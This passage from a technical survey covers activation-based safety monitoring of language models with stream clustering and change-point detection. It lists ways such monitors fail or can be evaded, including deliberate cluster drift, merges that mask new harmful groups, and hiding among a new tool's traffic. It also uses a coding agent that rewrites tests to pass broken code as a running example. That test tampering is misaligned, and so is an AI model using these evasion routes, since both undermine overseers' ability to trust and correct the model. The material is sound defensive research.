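The radius formula also subtracts one large number from another, which computers do badly when the two are nearly equal. Lang and Schubert (2020), in *BETULA*, show that clusters far from the origin can end up with a radius that is much too small, or even with a negative number under the square root. Massive activations make this worse. The Qwen3-8B coordinate of 17,664 mentioned earlier has a square of about 312 million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 32 apart, so a squared radius of 10 could come out as 0 or 32. Using 64-bit numbers mostly hides the problem at this scale. Lang and Schubert's remedy is to store the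 centre μ and the sum S of squared distances from it. Merging clusters A and B then works like this:

n = n_A + n_B

μ = μ_A + (n_B/n)(μ_B − μ_A)

S = S_A + S_B + (n_A n_B/n)‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

The radius is √(S/n). In the example, adding (2, 5) gives S = 2 + 0 + (2/3) × 9 = 8 and a radius of √(8/3) = 1.63, as before. When B is a single point, the formula for μ is the sequential k-means update.

BIRCH arranges its summaries in a tree, so it compares a new point with a few candidates at each level instead of with every cluster. The point joins the nearest summary if the merged radius stays below a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. When memory runs out, BIRCH raises the threshold and builds a smaller tree from the existing summaries. However, it has no way to give old data less weight, so a topic popular two years ago counts as much as one popular today.

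### CluStream

CluStream, the algorithm Aggarwal and colleagues introduced, adds time to these summaries. Each micro-cluster also stores the sum of its points' arrival times and the sum of their squares. Batch k-means on an initial sample creates q micro-clusters, and q then stays fixed. For each new point, CluStream does the following:

1. It finds the micro-cluster with the nearest centre.
2. It compares the distance with that cluster's boundary, which is a multiple of its radius. The experiments used a multiple of 2. A cluster with only one point has no usable radius, so its boundary is the distance to the closest other cluster.
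3. If the point is inside the boundary, CluStream adds it to the totals.
4. If the point is outside, it starts a new micro-cluster with its own identity number. To make room, CluStream deletes a micro-cluster that has received nothing recent. If there is none, it merges the two closest and keeps the identity numbers of both.

The example cluster with centre (2, 3) and radius 1.63 has a boundary of 3.27. A point at (4, 5) is 2.83 from the centre, so it joins the cluster. A point at (6, 6) is 5 away, so it starts a new one.

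CluStream chooses which clusters to delete by estimating, from the stored times, when each cluster's latest points arrived. It can therefore delete a large inactive cluster before a small active one.

An analyst can produce the final clusters at any time in a separate step, which applies k-means to the micro-cluster centres and weights each centre by its number of points. The analyst can also choose which period to cluster. For example, subtracting last week's saved totals from today's leaves only the points that arrived since. CluStream saves many copies of these totals from the recent past and few from the distant past. For a stream that runs for 100 years and is timed in seconds, about 95 copies are enough to match any requested period to within a factor of two, and about 32,000 are enough to match it to within 0.2%.

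One weakness of this design for anomaly detection is that every stray point takes up a full slot. This happens because, as Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge, an outlier and the first point of a new cluster look the same until more points arrive. If 0.1% of requests in the running example fell outside every cluster's boundary, a new micro-cluster would appear about every 9 seconds. With 1,000 slots, the strays could fill the memory ten times a day, and CluStream might delete or merge clusters of ordinary traffic to make room for them.

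### DenStream

DenStream avoids this by holding stray points apart until enough similar ones arrive. It also makes old points fade. A point of age t has the weight

2^(−λt)

so its weight halves every 1/λ units of time. A micro-cluster's weight is the sum over its points, and the algorithm can update it without the points by multiplying all the running totals by the same factor. This leaves the centre and radius unchanged, but the next point has more influence. After one half-life, the example cluster has N = 1.5 and LS = (3, 4.5), and its centre is still (2, 3). A new point at (5, 3) now moves the centre to (3.2, 3), whereas without fading it would have moved to (2.75, 3).

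DenStream adds each new point to the nearest established micro-cluster if the resulting radius would be no larger than a limit ε. Otherwise, it applies the same test to the nearest outlier micro-cluster. If the point fails both tests, it starts a new outlier micro-cluster.

DenStream distinguishes established micro-clusters from outlier micro-clusters by weight. An established micro-cluster must have a weight of at least β × μ, where μ is the weight of a dense region and β is a fraction that relaxes the requirement (Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho, 2021, *DenDrift*). If μ is 100 and β is 0.2, the cut-off is 20. With a half-life of a week, a topic that brings in r requests a day settles at a weight of about 10r, so it needs about two requests a day to stay established. An outlier micro-cluster becomes established when it reaches the cut-off. At regular checks, DenStream deletes established clusters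 that have faded below the cut-off and outlier clusters that have grown too slowly for their age.

DenStream forms its final clusters by running DBSCAN, a batch algorithm that joins dense regions lying close together, on the established micro-clusters. A chain of neighbouring micro-clusters can become one long or curved cluster, a shape k-means can't produce.

The merging test can miss anomalies because the radius is an average, so one distant point hardly changes it in a heavy cluster. By the formula above, a micro-cluster with a weight of 10,000, a radius of 5 and a limit of 6 would accept a point more than 330 units from its centre. If no other cluster were nearer, the cluster for the service's busiest topic could absorb an extreme anomaly without raising an alarm. A monitor built on DenStream should therefore also check the distance from the point to the centre. According to Lang and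 Schubert, many implementations of BIRCH already use the distance between centres instead of the radius.

### DBSTREAM

DBSTREAM, which Michael Hahsler and Matthew Bolaños published in 2016, assigns points to micro-clusters by their distance to the centres. The operator sets one radius r for all micro-clusters. A point joins every micro-cluster whose centre is within r, or starts a new one if there is none. Micro-cluster weights fade as in DenStream, and the algorithm checks at fixed intervals for micro-clusters whose weight has fallen too low and removes them.

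In DBSTREAM, a point can belong to two micro-clusters, so the algorithm can measure how much traffic falls where they overlap. It joins two micro-clusters in the final result only if they share a large enough proportion of their points. If each has a weight of 100 and they share 40, the proportion is 0.4, above the threshold of 0.3 that R Documentation's *DBSTREAM Clustering Algorithm* suggests for two-dimensional data. If they share only 2, they stay separate even though their edges overlap. For activations, this could keep two neighbouring behaviours separate when little traffic falls between them.

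*COMPASS* (Campana and Delmastro, 2023) cites a comparison of ten popular stream-clustering algorithms in which DBSTREAM was one of the two best. But DBSTREAM's default settings would fade points too quickly here. In the R version, a point's weight halves by default after 1,000 further points, which takes less than 9 seconds in the running example. All the traffic together would then have a weight of about 1,440. Welsh requests, at 0.1% of traffic, would average about 1.4, below the default minimum of 3 for a dense cluster, so the monitor would treat Welsh as noise. A half-life of a week would require a fading rate 70,000 times lower.

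### Points that wait in a buffer

Stream novelty detection starts with known classes and checks whether later data belong to them. A point that fits no cluster goes into a buffer of unknowns, which the algorithm periodically clusters. Scattered points stay in the buffer until they expire. A dense group becomes a new cluster, which the algorithm classifies as an extension of something known or as a novelty.

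OLINDDA, one of the earlier systems, decides whether a new group is an extension or a novelty by measuring its distance from the global centre, the average of all the cluster centres. Its successor MINAS, which can use CluStream for its clusters, measures the distance to the nearest known cluster instead. Suppose the known clusters are at 0 and 100 on a line, so that the global centre is 50, and the threshold is 10. OLINDDA classifies a new group at 50 as an extension because it is at the global centre, while MINAS classifies it as a novelty because the nearest cluster is 50 units away. A group at 103 is a novelty under OLINDDA's rule and an extension under MINAS's, since it is 53 units from the global centre but only 3 from the nearest cluster. MINAS's rule is more suitable for a language model, whose clusters may be spread over many languages and tasks with large gaps in between.

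Even so, the label "extension" would often be wrong for safety purposes. When a coding agent rewrites the tests to make a broken program pass, its activations may form a dense group close to those from ordinary test editing. MINAS would classify the group as an extension of a known class, and a monitor that alerts only on novelties would miss it. Some of the worst misbehaviour may differ only slightly from honest work, so an operator would have reason to look at extensions too, at least when they grow quickly.

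### From clusters to alarms

The simplest alarm goes off when a vector lies far from every established micro-cluster, and it can do so while the request is still in progress. The outlier detector in the R version of DBSTREAM treats a point as an outlier if its distance from every dense micro-cluster is more than a set multiple of r, by default 2r. Zubaroğlu and Atalay (2020), in *Data Stream Clustering*, also count points in small, sparse clusters far from the others as potential outliers, which catches the second and third copies of an unusual request as well as the first.

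A new dense group gives stronger evidence, but only after several similar requests have arrived. With DenStream, the monitor would naturally raise the alarm when an outlier micro-cluster becomes established. CluStream can compare the micro-clusters' identity numbers at two times. Micro-clusters with only new numbers have appeared since the first time, and those whose numbers have all vanished have been deleted. However, a merged micro-cluster keeps the numbers of both its parts. If CluStream merges a new harmful group with an old neighbour to save memory, the comparison lists the result as a surviving old cluster, and the alarm never goes off. The monitor should therefore record new groups before any merging.

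The third alarm is for an old cluster that comes back, which Zubaroğlu and Atalay call recurring drift. A returning cluster may be harmless, like tax questions every spring, or it may be a jailbreak that the operator blocked in March and that works again in June after a model update. The operator can't distinguish these cases from the cluster's geometry, but can from a record of what reviewers concluded last time. DenStream deletes faded clusters, so it would treat a returning one as new. MINAS moves inactive clusters to a separate memory and checks that memory before it declares a novelty. An archive like this stores only 52 numbers and a reviewer's note per cluster. It can fail after an update to the model or to the compression, because the activations change and the old centres may no longer correspond to the same requests.

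These rules can also use information from outside the activations. Twenty similar requests from one account may come from a user retrying a failed prompt. The same twenty from twenty new accounts would be more suspicious, although the vectors look identical.

### How well the algorithms fit activations

Published tests of these algorithms used much simpler data than activations. Aggarwal and colleagues tested CluStream on two real datasets with 34 and 56 measurements per record and on synthetic data with up to 100 dimensions. They mainly measured how tightly the clusters fitted the data, not how many anomalies the clusters revealed. Any judgment about whether the algorithms would work on activations therefore rests on analogy and calculation.

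In high dimensions, an operator would have to set the radius almost exactly right. The imaginary data from the discussion of distance concentration has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its points lie about 64 units from their true centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Increasing the radius from 62 to 66 would therefore increase the share of ordinary points it includes from 0.2% to 99.8%.

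DBSTREAM also has trouble starting clusters, because it centres a new cluster on its first point rather than at the true centre. Two random points in these data are about 90 units apart, so with a radius of 66 the second point wouldn't join the first, and each request would start its own micro-cluster. DenStream avoids this because its radius for two points is half the distance between them.

Compression helps with both problems. If the same kind of data had 40 dimensions, a radius of 8 around the true centre would include about 99% of points. The same radius around a typical first point would include about 19%, which is enough for a cluster to start growing. Real activations are correlated, so they should behave more like this 40-dimensional data than their 4,096 coordinates suggest, but the operator would need to measure this for each model and layer.

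A single radius may also not suit every cluster. Requests to translate a short sentence might form a tight cluster, and requests for fiction a very loose one. A radius large enough for the fiction could group together honest and dishonest versions of a narrower task. In *TNStream*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2025) write that existing stream clustering algorithms still have difficulty handling uneven densities, irregular shapes and high dimensions at the same time. Their method sets the radius from local similarity. COMPASS, which Campana and Delmastro designed to recognise what a smartphone user is doing, sets it from the data in each time window, assuming that consecutive measurements probably belong to the same activity. This assumption fails for consecutive requests from unrelated users but is more plausible for consecutive tokens in one answer.

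CluStream's boundary adapts to each cluster, but the operator must choose q, the number of micro-clusters. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend many more micro-clusters than there are natural groups. If q is too small, the algorithm keeps merging groups that should be separate, and more anomalies fall within the wider boundaries of the merged clusters. If q is too large, ordinary topics break into fragments, and each new fragment looks like a new group. The fading rate has a similar trade-off. With a short half-life, a topic that is quiet over the weekend looks new on Monday, while with a long one, clusters remain after the traffic that created them has stopped.

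An operator without labelled examples of misbehaviour can still choose these settings to produce a tolerable number of alarms on ordinary traffic, but can't tell from that number how many harms the monitor would miss.

Grid-based algorithms, which divide space into cells and count the points in each, are clearly unsuitable. Cutting each of 40 dimensions in half produces about 1.1 trillion cells, so more than 99.999% of them could be empty after a day with 10 million requests. Outlier detectors that count the neighbours within a fixed distance are also ineffective for high-dimensional streams, according to Zubaroğlu and Atalay.

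A more promising approach is projected clustering, in which each cluster has its own set of relevant dimensions. Aggarwal, Han and colleagues introduced a streaming version, HPStream, in *A Framework for Projected Clustering of High Dimensional Data Streams*. HPStream keeps the dimensions in which a cluster's points vary least, whereas PCA keeps the directions of highest variance, so HPStream might preserve evidence that PCA would discard. However, it can keep dimensions that are useless because they never vary, and it can miss a harm that shows up only in dimensions the cluster has discarded.

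Rare but harmless topics would cause false alarms even with better geometry. If the service receives one Occitan poem a month and the half-life is a week, each poem's weight falls to 0.05 by the time the next one arrives, so the monitor would raise an alarm every time. A reviewer could mark the region as harmless and exempt it from fading, but then a harmful request written as an Occitan poem might fall in that region.

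### Adapting or staying fixed

The monitor has to learn new harmless topics, or the alarms will pile up. The same mechanism teaches it new harms. With DenStream's cut-off of 20, the time until a new kind of request counts as established depends on how often it arrives and how quickly old requests fade:

| New requests per day | Half-life of 7 days | Half-life of 30 days | No fading |
|---|---|---|---|
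| 1 | Never | 27 days | 20 days |
| 2 | 47 days | 11 days | 10 days |
| 4 | 7 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 20 | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

The table assumes that the requests arrive steadily and fall into one micro-cluster. The rates are the same for harmless requests, such as those about medieval poetry, and harmful ones, such as those in which agents tamper with tests. Out of 10 million requests a day, 20 of the same kind are enough to count as normal within a day. Raising the cut-off to 20,000 would multiply the rates by a thousand, so a harmful behavior would need 20,000 requests a day to count as normal that quickly. But with a half-life of 7 days, a harmless topic with 1,000 requests a day would never count as normal, and each of those requests could raise an alarm.

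Harmful requests can also come to be treated as normal without forming a new cluster, if an existing cluster drifts towards them. Suppose a cluster's centre moves by a tenth of its radius each day as the traffic changes. Each day's requests fit the cluster, yet after 100 days the centre is 10 radii from where it started. An attacker could cause this drift deliberately. CEDAS, the algorithm that COMPASS extends, slows the drift by updating a cluster's centre only when a point falls in the outer half of its radius, but a steady supply of points near one edge would still move the centre. A simple additional safeguard would be to save each cluster's original centre and raise an alarm when the current centre is too far from it.

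A frozen reference set, such as the 200 clean examples that Min and colleagues use, doesn't have this problem. A harm that was abnormal at calibration stays abnormal, even if it arrives a million times. But everything else new stays abnormal too. If the service later lets users upload spreadsheets, and 5% of requests include one, a frozen monitor might raise 500,000 extra alarms a day. An update to the language model could be worse, since it may shift the activations of every request. And if the misbehaviour was already common when the operator collected the reference set, a frozen monitor will keep treating it as normal.

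Periodic relearning falls between the two. Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho cite experiments in which drift damaged DenStream's clusters even though the algorithm gradually reduces the weight of old data, so their system resets DenStream after detecting a lasting change and builds new clusters from new traffic. This is risky for a safety monitor because it would treat whatever the model does in the first hours after a reset as normal, including faulty behavior if a faulty model update triggered the reset.

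An operator could instead run a frozen and an adaptive monitor side by side and review the requests that only the frozen one rejects. The adaptive monitor accepts these requests because they have become common since calibration. In the spreadsheet example there would be 500,000 of them a day, but they might form only a few dozen clusters, and a reviewer could read a sample from each.

The operator could also require a person to approve each new dense group before it counts as normal. Harmful behaviour would then not count as normal just because it was frequent. However, the reviewer approves a region of activation space, which can contain more than one behaviour. If honest and dishonest test editing fall in the same micro-cluster and the reviewer's sample contains only honest cases, the approval covers both.

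## Detecting a shift in the whole stream

During drift like that of the tax season, every request still falls inside an established cluster, so the alarms for single vectors and new groups don't go off. The monitor can detect this drift only by comparing summaries of the whole stream over time.

### What the monitor tracks

Stream clustering already produces three useful summaries: the share of traffic in each cluster, the average distance from a vector to its nearest centre, and the share of vectors that match no cluster. Tax season changes only the share of traffic in each cluster. If users start uploading spreadsheets, the average distance and the unmatched share rise until the clusters adapt, so an operator should also measure both against a frozen copy of the clusters.

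A chi-squared test can compare cluster shares with their usual values:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the number of requests in cluster i and Eᵢ is the number expected from its usual share. Suppose 80 of 1,000 requests concern tax when the expected number is 50. The tax cluster contributes 30²/50 = 18 and all other traffic contributes 30²/950 = 0.9, for a total of 18.9. With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 10.8 about once in 1,000 tests.

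### CUSUM

A small but lasting change may never look extreme in any single hour. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for noise, often half the smallest shift worth detecting. In normal traffic, subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero. After an upward shift larger than k, the sum climbs until it crosses the threshold h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts.

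Suppose 0.1% of requests in the running example normally match no cluster, which is about 417 an hour with a standard deviation of 20. Then suppose the rate rises by 5%, or 21 requests an hour. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal would take about a day and a half to go off, while CUSUM with k = 10 and h = 100 would take about 10 hours. Each would raise a false alarm roughly once a month.

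*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that the last time the sum was zero is also an estimate of when the shift began. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to risk scores across the turns of a conversation and cites a proof that no method detects a change faster than CUSUM at the same false alarm rate. The proof requires knowing the distributions before and after the change, but operators rarely know the distribution after it.

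The closest published test on a language model's hidden states uses CUSUM without clustering. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen3 models that choose among fixed options, such as news topics. They averaged the final-layer activations over each input and measured the average's distance to the nearest inputs in a reference set. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a shifted source.

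When all the later items came from a new domain, CUSUM on this distance detected 97% of the shifts in one model and 98% in the other, after 11 or 12 items on average. When only the mix of familiar categories changed, it detected none. A chi-squared test on the models' predicted labels detected 95% and 99% of those shifts, after about 36 items. A stream-clustering monitor has no such labels, but the share of items in each cluster could probably serve the same purpose.

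Saeed and colleagues set every detector to raise false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams, but their false alarm rates on new streams ranged from 2% to 10%. Even the mildest shift they tested changed a quarter of the items, whereas harmful requests might make up a tiny fraction of real traffic.

### Comparing two windows

CUSUM needs a normal average to compare against. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, instead compares older and newer parts of the same stream. It keeps a window of recent measurements and tries many ways of cutting it in two. If the averages on either side of a cut differ by more than a limit ε, it deletes the older part and reports a change. For measurements between 0 and 1, the limit is

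ε = √[(1/2m) ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ controls the chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 requests in each part and δ = 0.002, ε is 0.042. A cluster with 5% of traffic would have to grow to more than 9% for ADWIN to detect the change within those 20,000 requests, which take less than three minutes to arrive. With a refined limit that uses the measurements' variance, a rise of about 2 percentage points would be enough. ADWIN needs little memory because it stores the window as a few summaries. But once it deletes the older part, it compares later traffic with the new traffic, even if the new traffic is harmful.

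Both methods track a single number. A kernel two-sample test compares whole sets of vectors and can find changes that leave the average untouched. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The test statistic is the average similarity within the old set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between the sets. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

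Suppose half the old vectors lie at −1 and half at +1, and every new vector lies at 0. Both sets average 0. With σ = 1, the similarity averages 0.57 within the old set, 1 within the new set and 0.61 between them, so the statistic is about 0.35. To judge whether a value is large, the monitor repeatedly shuffles the old and new vectors together and recomputes the statistic.

Comparing two sets of 1,000 vectors takes about 2 million similarity calculations, so a busy service would have to run the test on samples. It would also have to save some actual vectors, because micro-cluster totals aren't enough. The test has little power if σ is much smaller than the typical distance between vectors, because every pair then looks dissimilar. This is likely to happen in high dimensions without careful scaling.

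### Average run length and e-detectors

A monitor that runs a test with a 1% false positive rate every hour will raise a false alarm about every four days. For tests that run continuously, a more useful measure is average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. In the running example, one false alarm a day means an average run length of 10 million requests. A false alarm can come much sooner than the average, with a 4% chance of one within the first hour if false alarms arrive at a constant rate.

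CUSUM's run length depends on the distribution of normal data, which is hard to know for activations. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced e-detectors, which can guarantee a run length without assuming a particular shape for that distribution. An e-detector works like a series of bets that the stream has changed.

At every observation, an imaginary gambler puts one new dollar into the game and bets it along with all earlier winnings. The rules ensure that no bet makes money on average while the stream is unchanged. In one version, the total wealth M follows

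M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) (1 + λ_t r_t)

where r_t is the return on the latest observation and λ_t is the fraction at stake. After t observations the gambler has put in t dollars, so without a change the expected wealth is at most t. If the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, the average run length must therefore be at least 1/α. For one false alarm a day, the threshold is 10 million dollars.

Such a high threshold delays detection less than it might seem, because wealth grows exponentially after a real change. If each observation earns 5%, a gambler starting from zero reaches 1,000 dollars after 80 observations and 10 million after 268. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10 million dollars therefore makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer, while detection takes about 3.4 times as long.

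The designer still has to choose how large a change an e-detector should target. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, describes combining several e-detectors designed for different changes. The combined detector keeps the guarantee.

### Monitoring by betting

A bet on the wrong kind of change earns nothing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a monitor that learns what to bet on as data arrive. At each step it does the following:

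1. It estimates when a shift might have happened in the data so far.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish the items before that point from those after it.
3. It scores the next item with the classifier, and subtracts the average score of a calibration set collected before monitoring began. The difference is the return on the bet.

The classifier never trains on the next item or on the calibration set. Otherwise it could find a winning bet in an unchanged stream.

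The researchers tested several versions on streams with 50 to 100 ordinary items followed by 150 to 300 changed ones. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in another. The last dataset covered the periods before and after a software update in a hospital system where an AI tool drafts clinical notes.

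The learning monitors generally detected these shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measure, such as distance from the centre of the calibration set. The fastest version on the reviews used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the text. Learning directly from embeddings worked better than the questions alone on the clinical notes, where the update changed the drafts' whole structure.

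One fixed monitor measured movement along a direction that the researchers had derived from a written description of the ambience shift. It was slow to detect the shift even though the description was correct, so an operator who can describe a feared behaviour may still fail to find its direction in activation space. With yellow bills, the same approach roughly matched the embedding-based learner.

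These results support monitoring activations only by analogy, since the vectors came from separate text and image models. The method also assumes independent observations. Calibration sets of 30 were large enough in the simulations, which covered run lengths only up to 10,000, but they may be far too small for a run length of 10 million.

Suppose a fixed scoring rule has a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary requests. The average of 30 calibration scores has a standard error of 0.037, so in about one calibration set in six, the average is too low by at least 0.037. With the stake of 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues used, the gambler's wealth would then typically grow by 1.3% or more per request even without a shift, and would pass 10 million after about a thousand requests. The average run length could still look acceptable, because calibration sets with the opposite error would almost never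 cause an alarm. A million calibration requests would largely remove the problem, and the imaginary service receives that many in under three hours.

### When one threshold is enough

Accumulating evidence does not always help. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, an ICML workshop paper, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared sequential tests, which accumulate evidence, with a monitor that stops an answer when its safety score falls below a fixed threshold. A separate model supplied the scores in most of their experiments. They set the threshold on labelled examples to keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit. With n safe examples, this method cannot guarantee a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 safe examples.

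On mathematics problems, the threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the sequential tests and did so earlier, after about half the steps. On harmful conversations, a sequential test caught more in one dataset and the threshold caught more in the other. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. At a false positive rate of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when they used a specialised checking model, but only about 50% when they used the generating model's own token probabilities.

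One possible explanation is that the evidence within an answer is concentrated in a few tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites a finding that detectors reach an AUROC near 0.8 on the first token of a made-up passage but only about 0.5 on the tokens that follow. If most of the evidence is in the first token, adding up the later ones contributes mostly noise. When a whole stream shifts, however, each request may contain only a little evidence. Schirmer and colleagues did not test shifts of that kind.

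### Why averages miss rare harm

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and each harmful request scores 5 standard deviations above normal. The average over all requests rises by 5/100,000 = 0.00005 standard deviations. The standard error of an average over n requests is 1/√n, so for the rise to equal three standard errors,

n = (3 / 0.00005)² = 3.6 billion

At 10 million requests a day, detecting the shift takes 360 days, during which the service handles 36,000 harmful requests. The average would also have to stay otherwise constant for that time, since a seasonal change of 0.001 standard deviations would be 20 times as large as the signal. The required number of requests is inversely proportional to the square of the harm's frequency, so if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, 3.6 days would be enough.

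Averaging is the main problem here, since each harmful request has quite an extreme score. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, about 317 a day exceed 4 standard deviations. The 100 harmful requests would add about 84, which is 4.7 standard errors, so counting extreme scores could reveal the harm within a day. But real scores often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. If 10,000 ordinary requests a day exceeded the same threshold, the excess from harmful requests would take about 13 days to reach three standard errors.

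Clustering could do even better if all 100 harmful requests fell into one small, previously empty region, because the change would be obvious on the first day. But if the requests were scattered among the ordinary clusters, no cluster's share would change noticeably.

### Correlated tokens and conversations

The calculations above treat every request as independent, but tokens within one text are clearly dependent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of up to 500 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance in a token's activation. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that correlations between positions grow with depth, so this dependence may be a bigger problem for a monitor that reads a late layer.

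Suppose every pair of tokens in a 1,000-token request has a correlation of 0.1 on the monitored score. The variance of their average is then about 101 times (1 + 999 × 0.1) what it would be for independent tokens, so the request provides as much information about the average as 10 independent tokens. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent underestimates its standard error tenfold. A shift calculated as three standard errors is then actually 0.3, a level that ordinary traffic exceeds in 38% of tests.

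Using one vector per request removes this problem, but requests are still correlated because each new request in a chat usually includes the earlier conversation. A coding agent may also send thousands of related requests for one task. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat the whole interaction as the unit of analysis. A drift detector could do this by taking one measurement per conversation or account each hour. The operator could also set the alarm threshold by replaying past traffic in whole conversations, which preserves the correlations between requests.

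A change in conversation length can also cause false alarms. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, so the distribution of activations may shift if users start holding longer conversations, even if the topics and the model's behaviour stay the same.

### Finding the cause

An alarm for drift does not identify its cause. The pattern of change can suggest where to look first:

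| Cause | Likely pattern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Some clusters grow, and new languages or topics appear | Whether traffic from older accounts has changed |
| A new tool | The unmatched rate jumps on the launch date | Requests with and without the tool |
| A seasonal topic | Familiar clusters grow, then shrink | The same weeks last year |
| An attack | A small, tight group appears or grows quickly | Account ages and a sample of the requests |
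| A model update | Nearly all clusters move at once | The same test prompts before and after |

The test prompts in the last row are especially useful. If the operator replays a fixed set every hour, their activations should stay almost the same unless someone has changed the model or the software that runs it. If the activations from live traffic shift but those from the test prompts do not, the cause must be in the traffic. But two causes can overlap. For example, an attacker could wait for the launch of a new tool and hide among the unfamiliar requests it brings.

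A language model could help with the diagnosis. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs CUSUM on embeddings of an image stream. After an alarm, it gives a multimodal model the images that differ most from recent ones, and the model classifies the cause as a new class, a new visual style, corrupted data or a false alarm. A text version could give a language model the requests farthest from the old centres. Some operators already monitor drift without using activations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes this in an application with hundreds of millions of users.

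### Model updates and stale clusters

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) measured how much updates change activations in 23 pairs of open models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nearly every pair, one model was the original and the other was a version of it after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Raju ran 200 fixed prompts through both models, ranked the distances between the prompts' activations in each, and defined drift as 1 minus the correlation between the two rankings.

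Drift averaged 25.1% and ranged from about 10% to 42%. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused much less drift. The main text gives 0.7% for 8-bit numbers and 3.6% for 4-bit numbers, while the appendix gives 2.1% and 6.2%.

In the same study, when a model's accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Raju's measure raised a false alarm about 7% of the time, compared with about 40% for Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and adds up the remaining differences, so small, harmless differences across many minor directions accumulate.

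Even 0% drift on Raju's measure would not guarantee that old clusters still work. Rotating the whole activation space leaves every distance between prompts unchanged but moves every vector away from its stored centre. Suppose a cluster has a radius of 5 and a boundary of 10, and an update shifts all activations by 12 units. A request that was exactly at the centre now falls outside the boundary. It may also land in a different cluster and inherit a reviewer's approval meant for other requests, which is worse because no alarm goes off.

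Evidence from probes suggests that fine-tuning is the main danger to monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantization. It fell that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model, and in 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. Probes for private information degraded most often, and probes for refusals held up best. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that standard probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after one small model was fine-tuned, while quantization alone caused no comparable loss.

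The update usually preserves the information but moves it elsewhere in the activations. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. In a targeted test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 stale cases.

A similar method might work for clusters. The operator would run a few thousand saved prompts through both models and estimate the rotation R and shift b that best turn old vectors into new ones. Each cluster's centre μ would become Rμ + b, and its radius would stay the same. If the update also stretches some directions more than others, the old totals are not enough to compute the new radius, because they record only the cluster's overall spread. The operator would have to rebuild the clusters from new activations. The alarm thresholds may also need replacing, since Xie warns that old statistical guarantees may no longer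 hold after such a change.

Like a reset, realignment could hide a fault in the update. Suppose the new model tampers with tests on prompts that the old model handled honestly. Moving the old "honest coding" cluster to where the activations for those prompts now fall would mark the tampering as normal. The operator should therefore check the new model's answers to the saved prompts before moving any cluster centres.

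## Whether misbehaviour shows up as unusual activations

Clustering and drift detection can find misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour changes a model's activations in a way that can be distinguished from ordinary variation. Researchers have tested whether this happens in image classifiers, in language models they had trained to misbehave on cue, and in language models under attack. Detection ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

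### Clustered activations in image classifiers

Some of the first monitors to cluster activations were for image classifiers. The Box monitor, by Henzinger and co-workers, records the activations of one late layer on familiar images and runs k-means separately for each class. It then draws a box around every cluster. If the network classifies a new image as a cat but the activations fall outside all the cat boxes, the monitor raises an alarm. Lukina and co-workers later made the boxes adapt while the network runs, which comes close to stream clustering.

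*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the clusters contribute. It started from a simpler monitor that gives each neuron an interval containing about 95% of its normal values and counts how many neurons have values outside their intervals. Suppose normal images of a class produce values near (2, 2) or (5, 5) on two neurons. Intervals wide enough for both groups also accept (2, 5), which is unlike anything a normal image produced, whereas separate intervals for each cluster reject it.

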